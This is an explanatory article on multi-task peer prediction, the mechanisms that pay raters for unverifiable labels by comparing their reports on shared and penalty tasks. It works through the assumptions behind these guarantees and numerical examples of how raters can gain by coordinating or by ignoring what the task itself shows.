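# Similar tasks and independent raters: the assumptions behind multi-task peer prediction

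## What is multi-task peer prediction, and what does it take for granted?

Multi-task peer prediction is a method of paying for labels that nobody can check. A rater, who may be a person or a computer model, labels a batch of tasks. The payment depends on how those labels compare with another rater's, both on a task they share and on tasks they don't. Typical uses are flagging abusive images, grading essays in large online courses, and judging which of two chatbot answers is better.

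Peer prediction began with a 2005 mechanism by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), it worked only if the designer of the payments knew beforehand how raters' answers correlate. One later line of work avoided this requirement by asking raters to predict each other's answers as well as give their own. The multi-task approach, which began with Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), instead gives each rater several similar tasks and collects only their labels.

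### Why not simply pay for agreement?

A flat fee per label rewards speed. Kong (2019) points out in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that some people will answer many questions for the money without trying to get any right. An employer could check a random sample of answers, but Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that a sample large enough to make honest work worthwhile would waste a lot of effort. The remaining option is to compare raters with each other.

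The obvious comparison is output agreement, which pays a rater a dollar whenever her label matches a peer's. The ESP game, a 2004 image-labelling game, used a rule of this type. But raters can agree perfectly without looking at anything. If everyone moderating a forum marks every post "harmless", they all collect the dollar every time. Careful raters earn less because they sometimes disagree.

Paying raters for agreement can also reward one rater for misreporting when all the others are honest. Suppose nine posts in ten are harmless and each rater judges any post correctly 80% of the time. When a rater judges a post to be a violation, the probability that her peer judged it harmless is still about 0.62, because violations are rare and her own judgment may be wrong. She does better by reporting "harmless". Zhang and colleagues give the condition that rules this out, which is that the label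 a rater sees must always be the one her peer is most likely to have seen. They consider this a strong requirement.

### Signals, reports and confusion matrices

In the literature, a rater's signal is the label she believes is correct after doing the task, and her report is the label she submits. A strategy is a rule for turning signals into reports. The truthful strategy is to report the signal itself. An uninformed strategy ignores the signal, for instance by always giving the same answer or by tossing a coin, which saves her the effort of doing the task.

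Honest raters still make mistakes, and a confusion matrix records them. It is a table giving, for each true answer, the probability that a rater perceives each possible label. Zhang and colleagues report one for a dataset in which 18 raters judged whether chemical compounds were appropriate to synthesise. They used the Dawid–Skene model, in which each task has a hidden true label and raters err independently of one another:

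| True answer | Rater perceives label 0 | Rater perceives label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Label 1 | 0.283 | 0.717 |

These raters miss one answer much more often than the other, and a single accuracy figure would not show this. A second matrix in the same work covers the sentiment of 300 tweets, with four possible labels, and its correct-label rates range from 67% to 87%.

### The bonus and the penalty

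Dasgupta and Ghosh keep the reward for agreement but subtract the agreement that would have occurred anyway. In the simplest version, Ann and Ben both label post 1, Ann also labels post 2, and Ben also labels post 3. Each earns 1 if their reports on post 1 match. Each loses 1 if Ann's report on post 2 matches Ben's report on post 3. Post 1 is the bonus task and the other two are the penalty tasks. The designer picks them at random and the raters do not know which is which. (In the general version the designer estimates from several other tasks how often each rater gives each answer, and subtracts the rate of agreement that those frequencies alone would produce.)

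Matches on the penalty tasks show how often the two raters give the same report when they are looking at different posts. They give no information about the posts themselves.

Take a yes/no question where the truth is "yes" half the time, and two raters who are each right 80% of the time. On a shared task they agree when both are right, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or when both are wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That makes 0.68. On different tasks each says "yes" half the time regardless of the other, so they agree with probability 0.50. Truthful reporting therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. The same arithmetic covers the other things they might do:

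| What the raters do | Agreement on the shared task | Agreement on different tasks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is truthful, one always says "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is truthful, one reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

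Giving the same answer every time, which was the best strategy under plain agreement, now earns nothing. The strategy in the last row ties with honesty, and comparing reports alone cannot break the tie, because two raters who both swap "yes" and "no" produce the same pattern of matches as two honest ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider the swap unnatural and risky. They also show that it pays strictly less than honesty if there is some chance of being paired with a trusted rater who always reports truthfully.

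The average score of 0.18 hides very uneven payments. With one bonus task, a truthful pair in this example scores +1 with probability 0.34, −1 with probability 0.16, and 0 otherwise. The designer can add a constant to avoid negative payments, and can multiply the score by any positive factor large enough to cover the cost of effort. If looking at a post properly costs a rater the equivalent of nine cents, the factor has to exceed 50 cents per point, because 0.18 points must be worth more than nine cents.

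For raters with accuracies p and q, Dasgupta and Ghosh's expression for the truthful score simplifies to 2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) × P(yes) × P(no). If yes and no are equally likely and one rater improves from 80% to 90% accuracy while her peer stays at 80%, the score rises from 0.18 to 0.24, so the scheme rewards care as well as honesty. The score is lower when one answer dominates. On the forum where nine posts in ten are harmless, two 80% raters score about 0.065. That is still more than they would score by always giving the same answer, but the designer needs a bigger multiplier to make the effort worthwhile.

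### From two labels to many

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, rewrote this score in a form that extends to any number of labels. Their central object is the Delta matrix. For each pair of signals i and j,

Δ(i, j) = P(first rater sees i and second sees j on the same task) − P(first sees i) × P(second sees j).

A positive entry means the two signals occur together on the same task more often than they would by chance. In the 80% example, both raters see "yes" with probability 0.34, and chance would give 0.25, so that entry is 0.09. The entry for "no" and "no" is also 0.09, and the two mismatched entries are −0.09. The diagonal adds to 0.18, the truthful score from before. For the chemical compounds, the confusion matrix above (with label 0 true 61.3% of the time) gives diagonal entries of about 0.092, so a truthful pair would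 again score roughly 0.18.

The mechanism also uses a score matrix, a table of ones and zeros that marks which pairs of reports count as agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule puts ones only on the diagonal, so only identical reports agree. For any score matrix S, the expected payment on a bonus task is the sum, over all pairs of signals i and j, of Δ(i, j) times the score of the reports those signals lead to. Each row and each column of the Delta matrix adds up to zero. If a rater ignores her signal, every entry in a column is multiplied by the same score, so the column still adds up to zero and her expected payment is zero whatever her peer does.

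With three or more labels, counting only identical reports can go wrong. Suppose raters grade essays as weak, middling or strong, each grade is equally common, and the Delta matrix is as follows (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Middling | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Strong | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

Honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.26. If both agree to write "weak" for anything they find weak or middling, they also earn the two entries of 0.02, for a total of 0.30. They earn more by reporting less information because neighbouring grades tend to occur together.

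Identical-report scoring is safe when every diagonal entry is positive and every other entry is negative. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Their remedy is the correlated agreement mechanism, which lets the Delta matrix decide what agreement means. It runs in three steps:

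1. The designer works out the sign of each entry of the Delta matrix, and sets the score matrix to 1 where the entry is positive and 0 everywhere else.
2. The designer gives each rater at least two tasks, with at least one in common and at least three in all, collects the reports, and picks bonus and penalty tasks at random.
3. For each bonus task, the designer pays both raters the score of their two reports on it, minus the score of one rater's report on one penalty task and the other's report on another.

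In the essay example, "weak" and "middling" now count as agreeing, so honest raters earn 0.30 without merging anything. In general, no pair of strategies earns more than truthful reporting. Honest raters earn the sum of the positive entries in the Delta matrix. Any other pair of strategies also multiplies each entry by 0 or 1, or by something in between if the raters randomise, so the total can't exceed that sum.

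This guarantees what Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies pays more than truthful reporting by everyone, and any combination in which someone uses an uninformed strategy pays strictly less. Raters who look at the task and then relabel what they saw or report it less precisely can still earn as much as honest raters. In the example, raters who merged "weak" and "middling" would also earn 0.30, since the mechanism treats the two grades alike. Shnayder and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a rater who has already done the work has no reason to misreport it when misreporting pays no more than honesty.

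The designer needs only the signs of the entries, and can estimate them by splitting the tasks into two halves and using the reports on each half to build the score matrix for the other. The guarantee then becomes approximate, and the number of tasks it needs grows with the cube of the number of labels. Kong's determinant-based mechanism avoids the estimation. It counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each of two sets of tasks, and pays the product of the determinants of the two tables. It needs no prior knowledge and can work with as few as 2C tasks for questions with C possible answers.

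The raters don't have to be people. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bonus and penalty structure to federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In this setting, a party's signal can be its local model's classification of an image, and effort means training that model properly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a different peer prediction scheme to evaluate and train language models.

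### What the guarantees assume

All these mechanisms are designed for raters who want a higher expected payment and have no other stake in the answer. This excludes, for example, a reviewer who owns the restaurant. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the tasks, the raters and the errors, and papers differ in how strong these assumptions are.

Multi-task peer prediction assumes that, before examining a task, a rater holds the same beliefs about it as about any other task in the batch. Kong calls such tasks a priori similar. Raters may hold different beliefs, as long as each applies her own to every task. Dasgupta and Ghosh find this assumption reasonable for peer grading, where each task is an anonymous student's solution to the same problem. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, point out that it also requires the signal to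 contain everything the rater knows about the task. That excludes cheap signals, which are things raters can notice with little effort and report in place of a judgment, such as an essay's length.

The tasks must also be independent of each other, meaning that what raters perceive on one task should carry no information about what they will perceive on the next. Ten posts from unrelated discussions plausibly meet this requirement, but ten replies from one heated thread may not, even if nobody could tell them apart in advance. Papers often state the similarity and independence requirements together by saying that tasks are independent and identically distributed.

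Multi-task peer prediction assumes that a rater applies the same reporting rule to every task, and that the rule uses only the signal from that task. For the bonus and penalty mechanisms, Shnayder and colleagues show that the first assumption loses no generality if the designer shuffles the task order separately for each rater, because switching between rules from task to task then has the same expected payment as using their average throughout. Their argument does not cover a rater who looks over the whole batch before deciding what to report. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, notes that this is natural for a student who receives all her grading at once, or a conference reviewer who would rather not reject every paper in the batch.

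Raters must be at least roughly alike. The basic model of Shnayder and colleagues assumes that swapping two raters leaves the distribution of signals unchanged. Their mechanism requires only that the Delta matrix have the same pattern of signs for every pair of raters. With two labels, this means every pair's signals must be positively correlated, so Dasgupta and Ghosh can allow raters of different ability, provided each is right more than half the time.

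Finally, many versions assume that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. If a post really is a violation, then learning that Ann missed it should not change anyone's estimate of whether Ben did. Witt and colleagues write this as P(a, b | y) = P₁(a | y) × P₂(b | y), where y is the true answer and a and b are the two signals. The 80% example used this assumption to get 0.64 and 0.04. The proof for correlated agreement uses only the joint distribution of the two raters' signals, not a true answer, and Kong's own example of a task is whether the rater likes a particular restaurant chain.

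## Which step of the argument uses each assumption?

The proof that correlated agreement is informed truthful first rewrites the expected payment as a sum over the Delta matrix. This step uses most of the assumptions about tasks. The proof then shows that honest reporting maximizes the sum and that a rater who ignores her signal has an expected payment of zero.

### From the payment to the Delta matrix

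Suppose Ann reports F(i) when she sees signal i, and Ben reports G(j) when he sees j. (Random rules can be left aside. As Shnayder and colleagues show, some pair of non-random rules always reaches the highest expected payment.) The expected payment, which is the bonus score minus the penalty score, is

Σ P(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j)) − Σ Q(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j)).

Here S is the score matrix, and both sums run over all pairs of signals. P(i, j) is the probability that Ann sees i and Ben sees j on the bonus task. Q(i, j) is the probability that Ann sees i on her penalty task and Ben sees j on his.

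The same F and G appear in both sums, so the formula already depends on the assumption that each rater uses one rule for every task. Without that assumption, raters can cheat by agreeing on their answers in advance. Suppose there are four yes/no tasks, in the same order for both raters, and Ann and Ben agree to answer "yes, no, yes, no" without looking at them. They always match on the bonus task, but on two different tasks they match only a third of the time, because each answer is repeated on only one of the other three tasks. They therefore score 0.67. If the truth is "yes" half the time, honest raters score only 0.18 if they are right 80% of the time and 0.50 if they are never wrong.

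Shuffling the tasks separately for each rater removes this advantage. Ann's pattern then matches Ben's only by chance, so their reports agree half the time on both the bonus task and the penalty tasks, and they score zero on average. The averaging argument of Shnayder and colleagues extends this to any rules, because the payment is linear in how often each pair of reports occurs.

Kong's mechanism multiplies two determinants, so it is not linear, and she explicitly assumes that each rater uses one rule. Frongillo dropped that assumption and found that if Ben uses the same rule on every task, Ann cannot do better than reporting honestly, even if she studies all her signals before submitting any report. But the guarantee of informed truthfulness fails once both raters can depart from a single rule. In his example, the raters' signals always match and honest reporting pays 1/4 on average, while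 an alternating pattern like the one above pays 1. This pattern also requires a common task order, which Kong's mechanism prevents by shuffling the tasks. Shuffling would not help if the raters could restore a common order, for instance by sorting posts alphabetically.

Two more assumptions turn the formula into the Delta matrix. If tasks are independent, Ann's signal on one task carries no information about Ben's signal on another, and Q(i, j) is the product of two separate probabilities. If tasks are also identically distributed, those probabilities are the same on the penalty tasks as on the bonus task, so Q(i, j) = P(i) × P(j). P − Q is then the Delta matrix, and the expected payment becomes

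Σ Δ(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j)).

The independence step also explains why Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism uses different tasks for the two raters when estimating how often each rater gives each answer. If both estimates came from the same tasks, their product would include some real agreement about those tasks, and subtracting it would take away part of what honest raters had earned.

### Why honesty pays most and ignoring the signal pays nothing

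Honest raters earn the most because their score includes every positive entry of the Delta matrix and no negative one. This holds only if the score matrix matches the signs of that pair's Delta matrix, so the argument requires every pair of raters to share one pattern of signs.

A rater who ignores her signal earns zero because each row and column of the Delta matrix, P − Q, sums to zero. Row i of P sums to the probability that Ann sees i on the bonus task, and row i of Q sums to the probability that she sees i on her penalty task. The two sums cancel only if these probabilities are equal. If tasks have different distributions, the entries of P − Q still sum to zero overall, but individual rows and columns may not, and a constant report can then earn a positive amount.

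*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three tasks, each with its own distribution and score matrix. Honest raters score about −0.08 on average. If one of them gives the same answer every time, the average rises to about 0.15. In the paper's corrected mechanism, the designer subtracts the average of P(i) × P(j) over all possible pairs of penalty tasks before taking signs. The paper proves that this mechanism is informed truthful when each task's new matrix is symmetric and has no zero entries. Identical tasks do not need that extra condition.

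Informed truthfulness also requires that ignoring the signal pays strictly less than honesty, so the Delta matrix must have at least one positive entry. Shnayder and colleagues ensure this by assuming that any two signals lead a rater to different beliefs about her peer's signal. If the raters' signals were unrelated, every entry would be zero and careful work would pay no better than guessing.

The argument so far concerns expected scores. The conclusion that raters will be honest also assumes that their satisfaction rises in proportion to their score. Zhang and colleagues point out that student graders care more about their final letter grade than about the points behind it. A student just short of an A might well prefer a few guaranteed points to a gamble with a higher average.

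### Tasks that are exchangeable but not independent

Independence is stronger than the proof requires. Posts from one discussion thread may not be independent, but they can still be exchangeable, which means reordering them would not change what Ann expects before she reads them.

With exchangeable tasks, Q(i, j) is the same for every pair of different tasks, but it no longer equals P(i) × P(j). Q has the same row and column totals as P, so each row and column of P − Q sums to zero. The rest of the proof still holds if the designer takes the signs from P − Q. Mandal and colleagues make the same substitution for questions with related answers, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine.

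Much then depends on where the penalty tasks come from. Suppose each batch has an unknown parameter θ, such as whether the thread is calm or heated, and the posts are independent once θ is fixed. Let Pθ stand for the probabilities in a thread of type θ, and E for the average over types. If the designer takes the penalty tasks from the same thread as the bonus task, the matrix behind the payment is

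Δ_within(i, j) = E[Pθ(i, j) − Pθ(i) × Pθ(j)].

If the designer instead subtracts the agreement predicted by each rater's overall frequencies, pooled across all threads, the matrix is

Δ_pooled(i, j) = E[Pθ(i, j)] − E[Pθ(i)] × E[Pθ(j)] = Δ_within(i, j) + Cov(Pθ(i), Pθ(j)).

The last term is the covariance, across threads, between the two raters' signal probabilities. Calculating the penalty within each thread removes this batch effect, while using frequencies pooled across threads does not.

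For example, suppose half the threads are calm, with violations in 10% of posts, and half are heated, with violations in 90%. Raters judge any post correctly 80% of the time. Paying for identical reports gives these expected scores:

| What both raters do | Penalties from the same thread | Frequencies pooled across threads |
|---|---|---|
| Report each post honestly | 0.065 | 0.18 |
| Give every post its thread's usual answer | 0 | 0.50 |

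Honest raters earn 0.18 under pooling, and 0.115 of that comes from the difference between threads. Two raters who work out only whether a thread is heated, and then label all its posts accordingly, earn far more than honest raters.

Pooling can even make misreporting more profitable than honesty when the other rater is honest. Suppose Ann knows the thread is heated but judges one post harmless. The chance that Ben judged it a violation is still 0.62. Across all threads he reports "violation" half the time, so that report earns Ann about 0.12 on average, while "harmless" loses her the same amount. But within the heated thread, Ben reports "violation" 74% of the time. If the penalties were calculated from that thread alone, "violation" would lose her 0.12 on average and "harmless" would earn her 0.12.

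Shnayder and colleagues' method estimates the score matrix by multiplying the raters' overall frequencies, so applying it to reports from many threads together would give the pooled matrix. The designer would have to estimate the matrix separately for each thread, or from pairs of reports on different posts in the same thread.

Dropping independence also lets Ann use her signals on other tasks to predict Ben's report on this one. If the tasks in a thread share a parameter θ, those signals help her guess θ. With two labels and raters who beat chance, this is harmless as long as the penalties come from inside the thread, because the Delta matrix has the same signs for every θ and so honesty is best for each θ. With more labels, the signs may differ from thread to thread, and a rater who has worked out which sort of thread she has might gain by misreporting.

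### What shuffling can and cannot do

Random assignment can make different tasks similar from a rater's point of view before she sees them. If the designer mixes posts from calm and heated threads and gives each rater a random selection, every post is equally likely to be a violation as far as she knows. Randomizing the order of a fixed list of quite different tasks also makes them exchangeable. For a batch of m tasks with independent signals, the matrix that determines the expected payment is the average of the tasks' own Delta matrices plus m/(m − 1) times the covariance, across tasks, of the raters' signal probabilities.

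If the designer uses one score matrix throughout and picks the bonus and penalty tasks at random, a rater who always gives the same report earns zero however much the tasks differ. Her report is scored against the same mix of tasks in the bonus as in the penalty, so the two cancel. In the example from Mandal and colleagues, they did not cancel because the score matrix changed with the bonus task.

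The similarity lasts only until the rater looks at the posts, because she may recognize which thread a post comes from before she has judged it. Mixing the threads also lets their differences affect the payment again, as pooling did. The rater and a peer can earn about 0.50 if both report each thread's usual answer, while honest work earns 0.18. A designer who can identify the threads therefore does better to keep each one in its own batch.

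Defining the signal as a pair, the thread type and the rater's judgment of the post, formally satisfies the assumption that the tasks are identical. But the rater now has four possible signals and only two possible reports. The theorem covers raters who report the whole signal, so it no longer guarantees that reporting the judgment alone is best.

### What conditional independence adds

The proof does not refer to a true answer, so it does not require raters' errors to be independent given the truth. For example, suppose each image has a random number printed in the corner, and both raters perceive "violent" whenever the number is even. Their signals always match, and honest reporting earns 0.50, the highest possible score. Correlated agreement is informed truthful in this case, even though the labels are useless for identifying violent images.

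Conditional independence lets a designer treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. The Dawid–Skene model includes this assumption and has a separate confusion matrix for each rater. For a yes/no task, let Y be 1 if the true answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and let A and B be 1 if Ann and Ben, respectively, perceive "yes" and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ann is right with probability p and Ben with probability q, whatever the truth is. Then Ann's average signal given the truth is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)Y, and Ben's is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)Y.

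Any covariance between two raters splits into two parts:

Cov(A, B) = Cov(E[A | Y], E[B | Y]) + E[Cov(A, B | Y)].

The first term on the right is due to the truth, since it measures how far both raters' signals move with the correct answer. The other term is due to shared error, meaning whatever the raters have in common after the truth is fixed. In the Dawid–Skene model that term is zero, which leaves

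Cov(A, B) = prior × (1 − prior) × (2p − 1)(2q − 1),

where the prior is the probability that the true answer is "yes". Dasgupta and Ghosh's score is twice this covariance. If a rater is better at recognising one answer than the other, 2p − 1 becomes the probability that she perceives "yes" when the answer is "yes", minus the probability that she perceives "yes" when it is "no". For the chemical compounds, with label 1 as "yes", that is 0.717 − 0.095 = 0.622, which gives the same 0.092 as before.

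Two raters who share some of their errors score higher without being more accurate. Suppose each is still right 80% of the time and the prior is still one half, but one task in ten has a misleading feature that makes both raters wrong, and their remaining errors are independent. The part due to the truth is still 0.09, and shared error adds 0.071. The score is twice the sum, so it rises from 0.18 to 0.32. A designer who assumed the Dawid–Skene model, with two equally good raters, would infer from 0.32 that each was right about 90% of the time.

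Kong's paper treats these two uses of the score separately. Her proof that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do, does not assume conditional independence. She adds that assumption later to show that the payments rank raters by quality. A rater's quality is the squared determinant of the joint distribution of their reports and the true answers, which for yes/no questions is the squared covariance with the truth. Under conditional independence, the expected payment from comparing two raters is proportional to the product of their qualities. The difference between Ann's and Ben's expected total payments is then proportional to the difference in their qualities multiplied by the sum of the other raters' qualities. The ranking therefore needs at least three informative raters, since Ann and Ben would receive the same payment if they were the only two.

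### How the papers state the assumptions

Kong assumes that the raters' signals on every task come from one unknown joint distribution, independently across tasks. Raters may hold different beliefs about that distribution, and it need not be symmetric between them. For example, Ann may say "yes" when Ben says "no" more often than the reverse. Kong's proof uses independence between tasks twice, first to show that the expected determinant of each table of reports is proportional to the determinant of the true joint distribution, and then to multiply the expectations for the two sets of tasks. The result still holds if the tasks in a batch share an unknown parameter, provided each rater uses one rule throughout, because honesty then maximises the expected payment for each value of the parameter and therefore on average.

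Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, state the similarity assumption separately for each level of effort. Their raters can judge an essay by its length, its writing or its quality. For each of these methods, before a rater puts in any effort, her beliefs about what she would perceive and what others would perceive must be the same for every essay. They consider this much weaker than the version in earlier papers, which allows no signal except the one about the correct answer.

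Their version includes low-effort signals in the model, but these signals can still cause problems. In their example, raters judge writing correctly 90% of the time and quality only 70%, and good essays are usually well written. A rater who checks only length and writing already has about 99% as much information about a peer's signals as one who also judges quality. Their mechanism therefore compares answers among essays with the same low-effort signals, much as taking penalties from inside a thread removes the thread's effect. Their "conditional independence" assumption concerns one rater's signals at different levels of effort, not different raters' errors given the truth. Once a rater has judged the writing, her opinion of the quality should add no information about what others think of the writing.

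*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) also assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution. The raters know this distribution, while the designer knows only a set that contains it. The paper examines when a single payment rule can make honesty strictly the best response to honest peers for every distribution in the set.

For rules that pay separately for each of a rater's reports, which excludes Kong's, they find an exact condition. Each signal gives a rater a belief about her peers' reports on that task. For any overall frequencies of those reports, the beliefs behind different honest reports must fall into separate regions with straight boundaries. The boundaries must also shift with the frequencies in a way the designer can reproduce from the peers' reports on other tasks. Suppose there are three labels, and when a rater sees one, her peers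 are more likely than usual to see the same label and less likely to see either of the others. The boundaries then meet at the point that represents the peers' overall frequencies. When tasks are similar, the designer does not need to know these frequencies in advance, because the peers' reports on other tasks are a sample from them.

In this setting, letting raters change their rule from task to task does not affect what a designer can elicit. Conditional independence is used when the designer wants raters' probabilities for the true answer instead of their labels. Zheng and colleagues show that when there are two conditionally independent raters and the designer is unsure of the distribution, rules of this type cannot elicit a linear summary of those probabilities unless the summary is equivalent to the full set.

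Newer work keeps the same restrictions on tasks and strategies. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) constructs a mechanism for n labels that needs 2n tasks and makes honesty a dominant strategy. It assumes independent draws from one unknown distribution and raters who report task by task. Its guarantee does not cover strategies that use all the signals at once.

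The table lists the assumptions behind correlated agreement, together with conditional independence, which its proof does not use.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | Guarantee lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| One reporting rule for all tasks, or separate shuffling for each rater | Using the same F and G in the bonus and the penalty | Prearranged answers can earn more than honesty |
| The signal contains everything the rater knows about the task | Treating each report as a function of the signal | Reporting a visible feature can earn more than judging the task |
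| Identically distributed tasks | Making the rows and columns of the Delta matrix add up to zero | With task-specific score matrices, a constant report can earn more than honesty |
| Independent tasks | Writing the penalty term as P(i) × P(j) | With pooled frequencies, reporting the batch can earn more than honesty; penalties from inside an exchangeable batch prevent this |
| The same signs in the Delta matrix for every pair of raters | Showing that honest raters collect every positive entry | Some pairs can gain by misreporting |
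| Signals that carry information about the peer's signal | Showing that honest raters earn more than zero | Careful work pays no more than guessing |
| Satisfaction proportional to the score | Moving from expected scores to behaviour | A rater may prefer a safer score to a higher average |
| Errors independent given the truth | None in this proof; needed to read agreement as accuracy | Honesty still pays most, but scores may not rank raters by accuracy |

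## What goes wrong when raters can see that tasks differ?

Raters usually know something about a task before they judge it. When a maps app asks a user whether a restaurant serves wine, she can see whether it is an Italian restaurant or a burger bar, and that alone is a good clue to the answer. If raters can sort tasks into types, the tasks are no longer a priori similar, and the payments may reward recognising the type more than judging the task.

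### Reporting the usual answer

Suppose half the tasks concern Italian restaurants, 90% of which serve wine, and half concern burger bars, 10% of which do. These are the same numbers as for the calm and heated threads. Raters who check are right 80% of the time about both kinds of restaurant. The designer mixes the tasks, pays raters when their reports match, and draws penalty tasks from the whole mixture.

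| What the raters do | Agreement on the shared task | Agreement on different tasks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One is honest, one reports the type's usual answer | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Both report the type's usual answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Honest raters say "yes" to 74% of the Italian restaurants and 26% of the burger bars. If Ben is honest and Ann reports the usual answer for each type of restaurant, they agree on 74% of shared tasks, compared with 68% if she does the work. So Ann does better by not judging the restaurants herself, and she also saves effort.

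Her gain comes from the 26% of tasks where her judgment would contradict the type. On those tasks, as in the heated thread, Ben's report will probably still follow the type. In this example, a rater who follows the type alone gains whenever it predicts the truth better than she can. If both raters were right 95% of the time, they would earn 0.405 by being honest, and one who switched alone to the type's usual answer would get only 0.36. But if both switched, they would still get 0.50, which an honest pair could match only by never making a mistake.

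Ann may not think of this as cheating. If she weighs her judgment against what she knows about Italian restaurants and reports the more probable answer, she will report the usual answer every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh mention this kind of updating as one of the reporting rules a rater might use. Her labels would be right 90% of the time, more often than honest judgments, but they would be useless because the designer could have written them without hiring anyone. They would be wrong for every Italian restaurant without wine and every burger bar with it, while an honest rater labels 80% of these exceptions correctly.

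Ann has more information than a yes/no report can carry. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studies raters who perceive a number but must report yes or no. In this setting, several well-known mechanisms lose most of the equilibria they have when the signals are also yes/no.

### Matching the penalty tasks by type

A designer who knows the types can take both penalty tasks from the same type as the bonus task. (Dasgupta and Ghosh remark that some collections of tasks can be divided into homogeneous groups.) As with the threads, Ann then earns zero by reporting the usual answer, whether Ben reports honestly or also gives the usual answer. Two honest raters agree on 68% of shared tasks and on 61.5% of different tasks of the same type, so they earn about 0.065.

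Honest reporting is now a rater's best response when the others report honestly, but her expected score is only about a third of the earlier 0.18. If checking a restaurant costs her the equivalent of nine cents, the designer has to pay more than $1.39 per point to cover it, compared with 50 cents before. Her total also depends more on luck. If each bonus task has its own randomly drawn pair of penalty tasks, she needs about 430 bonus tasks, rather than about 58, before her expected total is two standard deviations above zero. Shnayder and colleagues point out that averaging over all available pairs of penalty tasks would reduce this noise without changing the expected payment.

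Matching removes only the types the designer knows about. Suppose the designer matches restaurants by cuisine, and two raters agree to say "yes" whenever a restaurant's name falls in the first half of the alphabet. If the names split evenly, the raters earn 0.50. A rater who tried this alone with an honest peer would earn zero, because a restaurant's name is unrelated to its wine. So a single rater can be tempted by a feature that predicts the answer, but an irrelevant feature is useful only to raters who coordinate.

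*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) includes an irrelevant feature of this kind in its model. Raters can either make an effort to perceive an object's quality or perceive, without effort, something unrelated to quality that looks the same to everyone. Shnayder and colleagues accept that coordinating on such a feature may earn raters more than honesty. As an alternative, they cite checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth, which Dasgupta and Ghosh consider too wasteful at the scale required.

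### Rebuilding the score matrix for each task

Sometimes there are too few tasks of each type to match them by type. A maps app might ask a hundred different questions about one kind of business and want to use any of them as penalty tasks. Mandal and colleagues designed their mechanism for this case. Their three-task counterexample shows what goes wrong if each bonus task is scored with the matrix derived from its own Delta matrix.

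On tasks 1 and 3, both raters perceive "yes" with probability 0.40 and both perceive "no" with probability 0.16. On task 2, these probabilities are 0.70 and 0.02. Two unrelated raters with the same overall frequencies would both perceive "yes" on task 2 with a slightly higher probability, 0.706. The score matrices therefore reward different reports on task 2 and identical reports on tasks 1 and 3.

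| Bonus task | Both honest | One honest, one always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0216 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.1912 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.0216 | 0.11 |

When task 1 is the bonus task, honest raters agree on it 56% of the time. But they agree 58% of the time across the two penalty tasks, because "yes" is so common on task 2, and so they lose points on average. A rater who always says "no" gains on average when task 2 is her peer's penalty task, because an honest peer says "no" to 38% of tasks like 1 and 3 but only 16% of tasks like 2.

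The corrected mechanism is called correlated agreement-heterogeneous, or CAH. For each bonus task b, it takes the signs for the score matrix from

Δ_b(i, j) = P_b(i, j) − the average of P_t(i) × P_u(j) over all pairs of different penalty tasks t and u.

The subtracted term now equals the raters' expected loss on the penalty tasks, so honest raters' expected scores again include every positive entry and no negative ones. In the three-task example, their average score rises from −0.08 to 0.19.

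A rater who ignores her signal can still earn something under CAH, but at most the sum of the positive column totals. Honest raters earn the sum of the individual positive entries, which is strictly larger if some column contains both a positive and a negative entry. The two conditions for informed truthfulness, symmetry and no zero entries, guarantee such a column.

Even when honest raters earn strictly more, the difference can be very small. In the three-task example, a rater who always says "yes" when paired with an honest peer earns about 0.15 under CAH, almost four fifths of the honest score, without doing any work. The designer therefore has to scale up the payments until the remaining 0.04 covers the cost of effort.

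Mandal and colleagues also give conditions under which honesty beats every other pair of strategies except a shared relabelling of the answers. Every task's matrix must have a positive diagonal, and the sum of each off-diagonal entry over the tasks must be negative. The three-task example fails the first condition because both raters say "yes" less often on task 1 than they would on its penalty tasks, which makes task 1's diagonal entry for "yes" negative.

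### How many raters it takes to learn the matrices

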